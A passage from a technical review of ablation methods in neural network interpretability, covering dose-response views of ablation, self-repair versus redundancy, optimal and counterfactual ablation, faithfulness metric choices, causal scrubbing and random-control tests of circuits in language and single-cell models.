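An ablation compares a component's normal value with one replacement. Two values aren't enough to tell whether a later component switched on when the first one was removed or had been responding to it in proportion all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the first component's value in steps, and they argue that the later component's response is proportional.

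The researchers studied four instruction-tuned language models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with seven to nine billion weights. The models judged short factual statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, and the researchers kept the pairs that a model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model. The metric was the average score of words such as "True" minus the average score of words such as "False", with the sign reversed for false statements.

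In each model, a *core* of one or two neurons (one in Llama) supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. Giving the core neurons the values they have on the partner statement reduced the models' combined score on the two kinds of statement by 53% to 57%.

Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m = \frac{1}{2}(a(x) + a(x'))$ and their contrast is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Replacing the activation with any value $v$ gives the dose

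$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on a true statement and the false partner, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. A dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false partner, doses of 1, 0 and −1 on the true statement give activations of 3, 2 and 1.

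| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own value | 1 | 1 |
| The midpoint, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

Here, zero ablation reverses the neuron's signal at double strength on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, instead of deleting it as intended. Replacing the activation with its mean over the dataset gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose varies between pairs. For example, if a pair's activations are 2.05 and 1.95 and the dataset mean is 2.1, the dose on the first statement is 2. Ahmad and colleagues therefore describe standard ablations as doses determined by the data rather than chosen by the researcher.

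They next measured how the contribution of each later unit $r$ changed with the dose. With the core held at dose $\lambda$, they replaced the unit's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, whose core they had dosed in the same way. The contribution $E_r(\lambda)$ is how much this lowers the score for the right verdict. It is positive if the unit supports the verdict and negative if it opposes it. Their proposed law is

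$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution when the core carries no true-or-false signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit responds to that signal. A unit with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, which works against it.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units from the models' weights alone, keeping those whose output most strongly promotes or suppresses words about truth or falsity. The core could influence 81 of these units. Of those, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

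A reliable slope shows that a unit responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. To test linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the results at doses 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at ½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. The response levelled off below −1, so they claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1.

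### Taking over, or ceasing to oppose

The law changes the interpretation of a component that seems to become active after an ablation. Suppose a unit has an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5. It contributes 0 in the intact model, 0.5 when the core's signal is removed and 1 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would conclude that an idle unit had taken over. Under the law, the unit was already subtracting 0.5 in response to the core's signal, which cancelled the 0.5 it adds regardless of that signal. Removing the signal ends the subtraction and changes nothing else about the unit.

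Ahmad and colleagues extend this account to the backup heads. Their method could test ten heads of the Mary-and-John circuit, and seven of them followed the law, all seven as counterweights. On this view, a head that looks like a backup was already opposing the name movers' signal before anyone ablated the name movers.

Earlier researchers had found much of this opposition. The late MLPs in Chinchilla and the neurons in Rushing and Nanda's study also lowered the right word's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues add evidence that the response is roughly proportional and that it applies to units that weren't selected for compensating. The weights give some independent support. Units whose input weights aligned better with the direction the core writes to tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However,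 alignment predicted a unit's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it is not specific evidence about compensation.

The evidence against a takeover is weaker than the evidence for opposition. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might have fitted as well, because the doses used to check the lines fall between those used to fit them. They also fitted averages over hundreds of statements. If a unit switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each statement, the average could still look close to a straight line. Fitting a line to each statement would be a better test.

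The evidence also comes from a single preprint, which tested one true-or-false task and one circuit in GPT-2. Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat Rushing and Nanda's measurements on ordinary text, where self-repair was noisiest. The same kind of ablation can give two prompts very different doses, which might explain that noise, but nobody has yet shown that it does. The two studies also disagree about rescaling, which accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, but their interventions differ. Copying in a value from a nearly identical statement need not shorten the running total, while copying one from unrelated text usually does.

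### Spare copies without repair

In the hypothetical network of 100 units, redundancy preserves the maximum of $u_1$ and $u_2$ when $u_1$ is ablated, without any self-repair. The second unit outputs 1 before and after the ablation, and no later component changes its output.

One way to tell redundancy from self-repair is to repeat the removal with every later component frozen at its value from the intact run. If freezing makes the loss larger, later components had been compensating. For the maximum, freezing changes nothing. The test works only for units that affect the output directly. Early layers act mostly through later ones, so freezing the later layers would hide the early layers' effect along with any repair.

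Redundancy also limits what a removal test can reveal about the information a unit carries. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, make this limit precise. Let $X$ be the activations of a set of neurons, $Y$ the quantity of interest, such as the digit in an image, and $I(X;Y)$ the information in bits that the neurons give about it. Two quantities then describe neuron $i$. The information it gives by itself is $I(X_i;Y)$. The information that disappears with it is

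$$I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i}) = I(X;Y) - I(X_{-i};Y)$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the other neurons. Their three basic examples use three neurons that are each 0 or 1, with one bit to know about $Y$.

| How $Y$ depends on the neurons | Bits neuron 1 gives by itself | Bits that disappear with neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three are copies of $Y$ | 1 | 0 |
| $Y$ equals neuron 1, and the others are unrelated | 1 | 1 |
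| $Y$ is 1 if an odd number of neurons are 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gutknecht and colleagues prove that the more information a network loses when a neuron is ablated, the larger the minimum loss of accuracy. A small loss of accuracy therefore sets an upper bound on the information that only this neuron can supply, alone or in combination with others. The neuron may still carry much more information that is duplicated elsewhere. If three neurons are copies of one another, for example, each carries all the information that the three carry together.

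A large loss is harder to interpret, because the proof gives only a minimum. The remaining neurons may contain all the information, but the later layers, whose weights are fixed, were not trained to extract it from them. Gutknecht and colleagues tested this on small digit classifiers by silencing each neuron in three layers of five. Across ten training runs, the information lost with each neuron had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the loss of accuracy. The measure therefore predicts the damage well in these networks, but the later layers also affect how much accuracy is lost.

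### Joint removals in Geneformer

Removing several units together can show how they depend on one another. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this with features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the activations of Geneformer, an 18-layer model trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells.

In the exhaustive part of the study, Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 features that were active often enough in layer 5, one at a time, and measured the effect on features in three later layers, using 20 cells for each ablation. This gave 1,393,850 links above a set threshold, with a median of 284 per ablated feature. Only eight features had no links, while 72 (1.8%) had more than 1,000 each.

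A separate experiment removed features in threes, using eight sets and 200 cells per test. For features $A$, $B$ and $C$, the measure was the effect of removing all three divided by the sum of their separate effects:

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

where $d$ is the change in a feature in layer 17 relative to how much that feature normally varies. The ratio for a single feature is 1.0 by definition. It was 0.74 for pairs, a median from 20 pairs in an earlier study by Kendiukhov, and averaged 0.59 for the seven triples whose members all relate to the same biological process. If each removal had an effect of 1 by itself, removing two together would have an effect of about 1.5 and removing three an effect of about 1.8.

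Kendiukhov interprets the falling ratio as redundancy that increases as more features are removed. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the individual effects in only 7 of 5,000 measurements, which Kendiukhov takes as evidence that the model has no gates that need several features at once.

The maximum and the product of $u_1$ and $u_2$ suggest a different reading. When units are spare copies, as in the maximum, removing both has a *larger* effect than the sum of their separate effects. The product, where both units are needed, gives a ratio of joint effect to summed effects of 0.5. Units that are both needed should therefore give a ratio below 1, and Kendiukhov's results are evidence against simple spare copies among the features tested.

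The features in each triple came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so each may depend on the one before. Removing any one of them would then do the same damage as removing all three, giving a ratio of one third. The ratio could also be lowered because a later feature that has already fallen to zero can fall no further. In either case, removing one feature already does part of the damage that removing another would do. This overlap is different from the redundancy that lets a network lose a part without harm.

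### Tests that tell the cases apart

Whether a test keeps or removes single units matters when the model has copies of them. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) used both tests on a small transformer with two encoder layers and two decoder layers of eight heads each. Each prompt included examples of symbols that stand for colours and of functions that rearrange them, and the model had to apply a function to new symbols. It solved 94% of unseen problems.

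Tang and colleagues traced the circuit back from the head that writes the answer, using that head's attention to the correct colour as the metric. By default, they ablated every head feeding into it except one. This finds heads that supply the same information, because any one of them is enough by itself, and removing only one would have changed nothing.

No single head was enough for another part of the circuit, which works out where a symbol stands relative to the function symbol. This requires two positions, and a different head supplies each. For this part, Tang and colleagues removed one head at a time instead, and removing either of these two had an unusually large effect, as removing either input to a product would.

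Both tests can miss units that matter. Gutknecht and colleagues describe information that any two of three units can supply but no single unit can. Removing one unit therefore loses none of the information, even though keeping only one recovers none of it. An ablation must remove two units together to show that they matter.

Tang and colleagues used such group ablations wherever heads had similar roles. One head tracks the colours in a function's output, and two others attend in much the same way. Removing all three eliminated the position information from the answer-writing head's input. By contrast, removing any single head in the model had little effect on accuracy. Group ablation is limited because the researcher has to know which heads to group, and because removing larger groups does more damage whatever their role.

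A third approach is to remove the circuit and search again in what is left. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* for a model's preference between living and non-living causes. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one such as "storm". They used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85% in GPT-2 small and in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with three to four billion weights. Qwen's circuit contained 1.74% of the model's edges, a compression ratio of about 57. The circuits in the other three models contained 7% to 13% of the edges, for ratios of roughly 8 to 14.

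Removing just the 20 highest-ranked edges destroyed the behaviour, leaving faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, a disruption above 0.9. Removing other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. Punzo and colleagues then deleted the most important edges in one test and the whole circuit in another, and searched the rest of the network again each time. Neither search found a strong backup circuit.

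The high disruption had already shown that the rest of the network, running as a whole, does not make up for the loss. Searching again can also find a backup that other components normally suppress, because the search can leave those components out. It can still miss a backup if two copies of the same signal remain, because EAP-IG can give both low scores. A backup might also depend on an edge the researchers had deleted, such as the connection from the input to the first MLP. That connection was one of the highest-scoring parts of the circuit, and many other computations may use it.

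The result also applies only to sentences like those used in the search. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the source of the sentences and the kind of word expected, GPT-2's original circuit chose the right kind of word in 5% of cases, compared with 86% for the full model. Other parts of the model must be contributing to the distinction on the new sentences, even though they provided no strong backup on the original ones.

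### Lost parts, wrong signals and changed inputs

A unit can strongly affect the output even if removing it changes little. Tang and colleagues showed this by giving one of their heads the wrong information instead of ablating it. The head passes on where each symbol stands in the question, and they swapped the positions of two symbols. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, and the answer scores moved towards the colours that the swap should produce. Random shuffles of position had no such systematic effect. Other heads can still supply the right positions when this head is missing, but if it carries the wrong positions, they compete with the right ones.

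A model that tolerates ablation can still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Tang and colleagues' transformer tolerates the loss of any one head, but it has learned to rely on the function symbol being in second place. Moving that symbol to the front, so that "A S B" becomes "S A B", reduced its accuracy to chance.

Training can also change how well a network tolerates losing units without changing its performance on new inputs. Gutknecht and colleagues trained some digit classifiers while silencing one random neuron in a chosen layer at each step. Silencing a neuron in that layer after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 points in networks trained without silencing. With all neurons intact, the two kinds of network recognised new digits about equally well.

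## How replacement values and control comparisons change the result, 2024 to 2026

A disruption value depends on the network's redundancy and self-repair. It also depends on how the test is run, particularly the value the researcher substitutes for a unit and the comparison used to judge whether the damage is large.

### Deleting information and inserting it

Researchers ablate a unit to remove the information it carries about the current input, an effect Li and Janson call *deletion*. The replacement value can also pass misleading information to later layers, which they call *spoofing*. It may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with what the remaining units carry and push later activations into states that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the network needs the unit's information.

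Suppose a feature equals the value of one unit, which is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, and damage is the average squared error. Mean ablation sets the unit to 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on every input. Zero ablation gives a squared error of 0 on half the inputs and 4 on the rest, for an average of 2. Resampling from random inputs also gives an average of 2. All three methods remove all the information the unit carries about the input, so the extra error under zero and resample ablation comes from spoofing.

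Mean ablation can also be more misleading than the alternatives. If the unit is −1 or 1 equally often and the feature is its square, the feature is always 1. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0, a value it never takes, and the feature drops to 0. A resampled value leaves the feature at 1. A researcher who used mean ablation would conclude that the feature needs the unit's information, even though both of the unit's normal values produce the same feature.

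### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson start from a question: what is the best performance the model could have achieved without the unit? Their answer, *optimal ablation*, holds the unit at the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's output on input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with the unit held at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The unit's importance is the average loss at $a^*$.

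No replacement that is independent of the input, including those used in zero, mean and resample ablation, can do less damage than optimal ablation. When the replacement is drawn at random, its expected damage is an average over the constants it is drawn from, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any extra damage is spoofing, because the optimal constant also gives the model no information about the input. In the two examples above, the optimal constant is 1 for the copied unit and either −1 or 1 for the squared one.

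$a^*$ has no formula in a real network, so Li and Janson started from the unit's mean and adjusted it by gradient descent. They compared the methods on every attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John sentences. Their reference was *counterfactual* ablation, a form of interchange ablation that takes the unit's value from the same sentence with different, random names.

| Ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
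|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual sentences | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from the reference, counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation is a sensible reference because it keeps most of the sentence the same, which limits conflicts between the replacement value and the remaining units. It is imperfect because a value from a nearly identical sentence can preserve information about the original. The two methods with the high correlation could therefore agree about a component and both be wrong.

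Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it, because any value a unit could take may convey something to later layers. Like mean ablation, it also preserves whatever is constant across the test inputs. If a unit is always 1, the optimal constant is 1 and the disruption is 0, even if the network relies heavily on that 1.

In a keep-only test with optimal ablation, the researcher fits a constant to replace each ablated unit or connection, which helps the circuit more than zeros or means would. Li and Janson report that their method finds smaller circuits with lower loss. Part of a high compression ratio may therefore come from the fitted constants, and the ratio isn't comparable with one from a test that used zeros.

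### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Joseph Miller and colleagues, lists six choices a researcher makes when calculating a faithfulness score: the size of the units; whether to ablate whole units, single connections or entire paths; the replacement value; the word positions to ablate; whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

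They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit, which had scored 87% when Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads with means at specific word positions.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Resample from sentences with three unrelated names | Lower, though not clearly so for connections |
| Ignore word positions when deciding what to ablate | Lower |
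| Calculate the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |
| Average the percentages of individual sentences | Higher |

The score above 100% is the most awkward of these results for Wang and colleagues because it comes from the test closest to their claim. They had described connections between heads at particular positions, and this test ablated everything except those connections. The circuit then favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

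The order of averaging matters because a percentage becomes very large when the full model's score is near zero. Suppose the score difference on one sentence is 4 for the full model and 3 for the circuit, and on another it is 0.1 for the full model and 1 for the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. On real sentences, Miller and colleagues found individual percentages in the tens of thousands. Even without these outliers, the percentages varied widely, so a circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

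The replacement value can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection into the transformer's attention head supplies only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing them with those from another input changes nothing, and the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. Zero ablation erases the positions, so under that test the connection does belong.

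Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods on this model. The searches used resampled values, or approximations to them, but the results were compared with the circuit needed under zero ablation, and all three methods appeared to make mistakes. Two of the methods also scored whole units instead of connections. Miller and colleagues adapted those two to score connections and compared the results with the circuit needed under resampling. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

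The two ablations in this example test different things, so neither is wrong. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for a researcher who wants the Mary-and-John circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all. Mean ablation suits a researcher who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary keep-only test runs the circuit's own units normally, so it can show that they are enough without showing that the researcher understands what they do. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a stricter test called *causal scrubbing*. The researcher specifies which units matter and which property of the input each one passes on, then replaces everything that should be irrelevant under that hypothesis, including irrelevant information inside the circuit.

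For example, suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a certain head passes on only the position of the repeated name. The researcher replaces the head's activation with its value on another sentence that has different names and objects but the repeated name in the same position. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer correctly. If the head also passes on the name itself, the replacement inserts the wrong name and the score should fall. An ordinary keep-only test would miss this error because the head would keep its original activation.

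The strictest version of causal scrubbing treats each path from input to output separately, so that information can't leak through a route outside the hypothesis. Most models have too many paths for this to be practical, which is why Miller and colleagues left path-by-path tests out of their experiments. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of 12 attention heads or none in each of 12 layers, which gives $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion, counting attention heads alone. A failed scrub can also be hard to interpret, since combining activations from many unrelated sentences is a likely source of spoofing.

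### Patching and zeroing the same circuit

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives a simple account of why copying in an activation and removing it can have different effects. Suppose a unit adds $\beta\,\alpha(x)$ to the model's score on input $x$, where $\alpha(x)$ is its activation and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. For two inputs $x_A$ and $x_B$, the changes in the score on $x_B$ are

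$$\text{patching from } x_A: \; \beta\,[\alpha(x_A) - \alpha(x_B)] \qquad\qquad \text{zeroing}: \; -\beta\,\alpha(x_B)$$

Patching measures the difference in the unit's value between the two inputs, and zeroing measures its value on $x_B$, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. If $\beta$ is 1 and the unit is 5 on $x_A$ and 4 on $x_B$, patching moves the score by 1 and zeroing moves it by 4. If the unit is 1 on $x_A$ and −1 on $x_B$, patching moves the score by 2 and zeroing moves it by 1.

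Khemais tested the two operations on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model, using five pairs of Mary-and-John sentences with different names, where the two people swapped roles within each pair. Khemais used a greedy search over 364 heads and MLPs to look for up to six whose activations, when copied from one sentence into the other, restored the first sentence's answer. Khemais then set the same units to zero and compared the sizes of the two effects.

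| Names | Share of the score restored by patching | Gap between the patching and zeroing effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 |

Knowing that patching restored the full score for Anna and Mike would not have helped much in predicting the effect of zeroing the same six units. The gap was smallest for the pair on which the search worked worst, so it is weak evidence that the operations ever agree. All five results come from one task in one model, but they fit Ahmad and colleagues' finding that different replacement values amount to different doses.

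### A circuit that fails alone

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how the image model CLIP recognises abstract concepts in icons. For example, it may recognise "angry" from fire and an upset face. For each layer, they trained a *transcoder*, a network that approximates the layer's MLP by adding up a few of 49,152 learned features. They then traced a circuit of these features for each image.

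The recovery test kept the circuit, ablated all the other features with random noise, and then restored those features step by step, starting with the most active. The score was the share of the concept's original logit that returned. The circuit alone scored close to the ablated baseline, about the same as a random circuit with the same number of features in each layer. The score was 0.50 with 3% of the outside features restored and 0.98 with 4%.

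Ding and colleagues repeated the procedure with the random circuit in place of the real one. The score stayed near the baseline however many outside features they restored. The real circuit's features remained ablated throughout, so the last step in effect tested removing that circuit, and the rest of the network could not produce the answer. The order of restoration also mattered, since when they kept the real circuit but restored outside features at random, they needed many more to reach the same score.

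The extra 4% of features that Ding and colleagues describe as a small complement could include a large share of those active on a given image, if the 4% refers to all the features outside the circuit. Each transcoder activates only 1,024 features at a time, about 2% of its total. Under the same reading, the set that passes the test has a compression ratio of at most 25, however small the traced circuit is.

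### Testing a circuit against chance

Researchers can compare a circuit's score with the scores of random circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned such comparisons into formal tests of null hypotheses in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024).

| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on an input | The circuit does not match the model |
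| Independence | The model's scores without the circuit are unrelated to its scores with everything intact | The rest of the model still carries relevant information |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge usually changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | The circuit is unusually faithful |
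| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Removing the circuit is unusually harmful |

The minimality test requires irrelevant edges, so Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges. They assume that the path contributes nothing.

A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests when the null hypothesis is not rejected. This is more likely with less data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, not by how much. A circuit with large errors would therefore pass if they went equally often in each direction. The test would also reject a circuit that always scored lower than the model by a trivial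 amount.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two were circuits in compiled transformers like the one that Miller and colleagues used, and these met the strict criteria well, as they should. The other four came from trained models:

- The induction circuit, from a small transformer, passed the independence and minimality tests.
- The circuit for argument names in Python docstrings, also from a small transformer, passed only the minimality test.
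- The Mary-and-John circuit and the circuit for a number above the first year, both from GPT-2 small, passed none of the three strict tests.

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the published Mary-and-John circuit, and about half from the published number circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits could therefore be compressed further at about the same faithfulness.

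All four circuits did much better in the sufficiency test. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30%. Larger random circuits are harder to beat because they are more likely to include the edges that matter.

In Shi and colleagues' tests of partial necessity, removing any of the four circuits did significantly more harm than removing random edges from outside that circuit. This was not always true when they drew the random edges from the whole model, possibly because removing a random set that includes a few essential edges can do as much damage as removing the whole circuit.

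For the two GPT-2 circuits, removing the circuit did more harm than removing every edge in the model, giving a disruption above 1, when the replacement values came from a similar sentence with key words changed. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. A plausible explanation is spoofing, in which the circuit's values from the altered sentence conflict with the values in the rest of the model. Replacing every value avoids this conflict because the model then processes the altered sentence consistently.

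### Random heads that matter more than chosen ones

In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) used random controls on Geneformer, a model of gene activity. The version tested had 18 layers with 18 attention heads each. Biologists often read attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other, so Kendiukhov tested whether attention predicts which genes change when an experimenter suppresses one. The intact model had an AUROC of 0.704, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

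Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, then zeroed the highest-ranked ones.

| Heads zeroed | AUROC | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | – |
| Top 20 | 0.703 | No |
| Top 50 | 0.701 | No |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | Yes, a decrease |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 | Yes, an increase |

Ablating 20 random heads did more damage than ablating the top 20, a comparison that holds the number of heads constant. Without this control, a researcher might have concluded that the score doesn't depend on individual heads at all. Ablating the random heads removed only about 3% of the performance above guessing, but the effect is statistically clear because Kendiukhov averaged over 280 suppressed genes.

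Kendiukhov concludes that the information is spread redundantly across the network and that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. The depth of the heads might be a simpler explanation. The intact score of 0.704 is the one Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13, and ablating a head can't change the attention in earlier layers. If the scores after ablation also come from layer 13, zeroing a head in a later layer could not have lowered them. Attention matches known regulation best in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads are probably there, while random heads come from all depths. This would also explain why zeroing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score exactly the same.

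The result also depends on the metric. Zeroing the top-ranked heads changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as zeroing the same number of random heads, even though the top-ranked heads looked unimportant for predicting the effects of suppression.

Another experiment, on scGPT, shows why one random set isn't enough for comparison. Kendiukhov zeroed 20 of the model's 96 heads, measured how well the remaining attention matched the database of regulatory links, and compared the result with those from several random sets.

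| Tissue | AUROC lost, top 20 heads | AUROC lost, 20 random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.039 | 0.063 ± 0.041 |
| Kidney | 0.046 | 0.077 ± 0.054 |
| Brain | 0.101 | 0.067 ± 0.045 |

The random sets varied so much that any one of them could have made the top-ranked heads look either important or irrelevant.

### Damage to other tasks

A random control can show that a circuit matters without showing that it matters for one task in particular. On Jonas and Kording's chip, for example, removing the transistors that every game needed would do much more damage than removing a random set. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani therefore ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to other tasks as well. They tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John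 sentences and school science questions.

Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy lost on task $A$ when the researcher ablates the circuit for task $B$. The *specificity gap* for task $A$ is

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task no more than removing the circuits for the five other tasks does. For circuits of attention heads and MLPs, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points when EAP-IG selected the components and 5.4 points when RelP did. Yet for most tasks, removing these circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same type.

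The circuits are unspecific largely because they share components. On average, the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, mostly MLPs, which a model may need for almost any task. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23%. A gap near zero could also arise if an ablation damages the model so broadly that it can no longer answer anything.

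A control should match the circuit in type as well as size. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs make up about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit. A random set matched only on size would consist mainly of attention heads, which are much smaller, so almost any circuit would look important by comparison. Matching by type is harder in the two Gemma models, which have only 26 MLPs each. Over 90% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits for these models were MLPs, so a circuit with a tenth of the model's components leaves very few MLPs for a control.

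Li and Subramani found much more specific circuits when they used individual neurons. Removing a task's own neurons damaged that task far more than removing another task's neurons did. But the neurons in the circuit varied between examples of the same task. Those that appeared in at least half the examples made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's EAP-IG circuit, compared with 88.6% for circuits made of heads and MLPs.

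### Closure tests

Random controls can also filter circuits proposed by a method that takes less compute. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped attention heads that tend to focus sharply on the same inputs. Xu's *closure test* then zeroes each group and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. For a group to pass, zeroing it must raise the loss and lower both accuracy and the correct word's logit. The damage must also stand out from the controls on at least one of these measures, and at most one control may raise the loss as much as zeroing the group does.

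Groups of heads from two ordinary language models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, passed on both artificial sequences and natural text. In OLMo, zeroing a group of five heads in the first layer raised the loss on the artificial sequences by 1.85, while zeroing five random sets from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average. Zeroing all 16 heads in that layer raised it by 1.78, slightly less than zeroing the group of five.

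The third model, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts, which sends each word through only some of its MLPs. Clustering found a group of heads in OLMoE that matched known head types about three standard deviations better than groupings based on random divisions of the data. These heads were active together, but the model did not depend on them for this text. Zeroing them *improved* its predictions, so the group failed the closure test.

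Xu expresses damage in standard deviations of the controls, which can be misleading because it measures how unusual the damage is rather than how large it is. On natural text, the loss for OLMo was 36 standard deviations above the controls, which Xu attributes to how little the controls varied. For Pythia, the same ablation was 1.95 standard deviations from the controls on loss and 52.5 on the right word's logit.

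Five controls are also very few, because a group no different from a random set would still do more damage than all five one time in six. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, which makes such a chance result much less likely.

### What a report of disruption should state

A disruption of 0.05 could mean that a network barely uses a circuit, that another part of it compensates, or that the test could not have detected the damage. To let readers judge, a researcher should state:

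- how many units the ablation removed, out of how many candidates, and at which positions in the input
- the replacement value, and the inputs from which it was calculated
- the metric, its value in the intact and fully ablated networks, and the order of averaging
- the damage from random sets of the same size, type and depth, with the number of sets and their spread
- the damage from the same ablation to other tasks
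- the faithfulness of the circuit alone, with the same replacement values

A small disruption value also calls for a positive control, an ablation that should cause serious damage if the test works. For Geneformer, this could be zeroing heads in layers known to affect the score. If chance performance is used as the score of the fully ablated network, removing the top 20 heads gives a disruption of about 0.005, and removing 20 random heads gives about 0.03. Readers can treat the first figure as evidence about those heads only if they know the test can give a larger one.

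## What counts as minimal, and whether one minimal circuit exists, 2024 to 2026

Even a well-controlled test does not show whether the circuit could have been smaller. Researchers often call a circuit minimal when their search finds nothing more to remove, but a better search might. Since 2024, computer scientists have defined "minimal" in several exact ways and worked out how hard it is to find circuits that meet these definitions. Others have asked whether a network contains only one such circuit.

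### Four meanings of "minimal"

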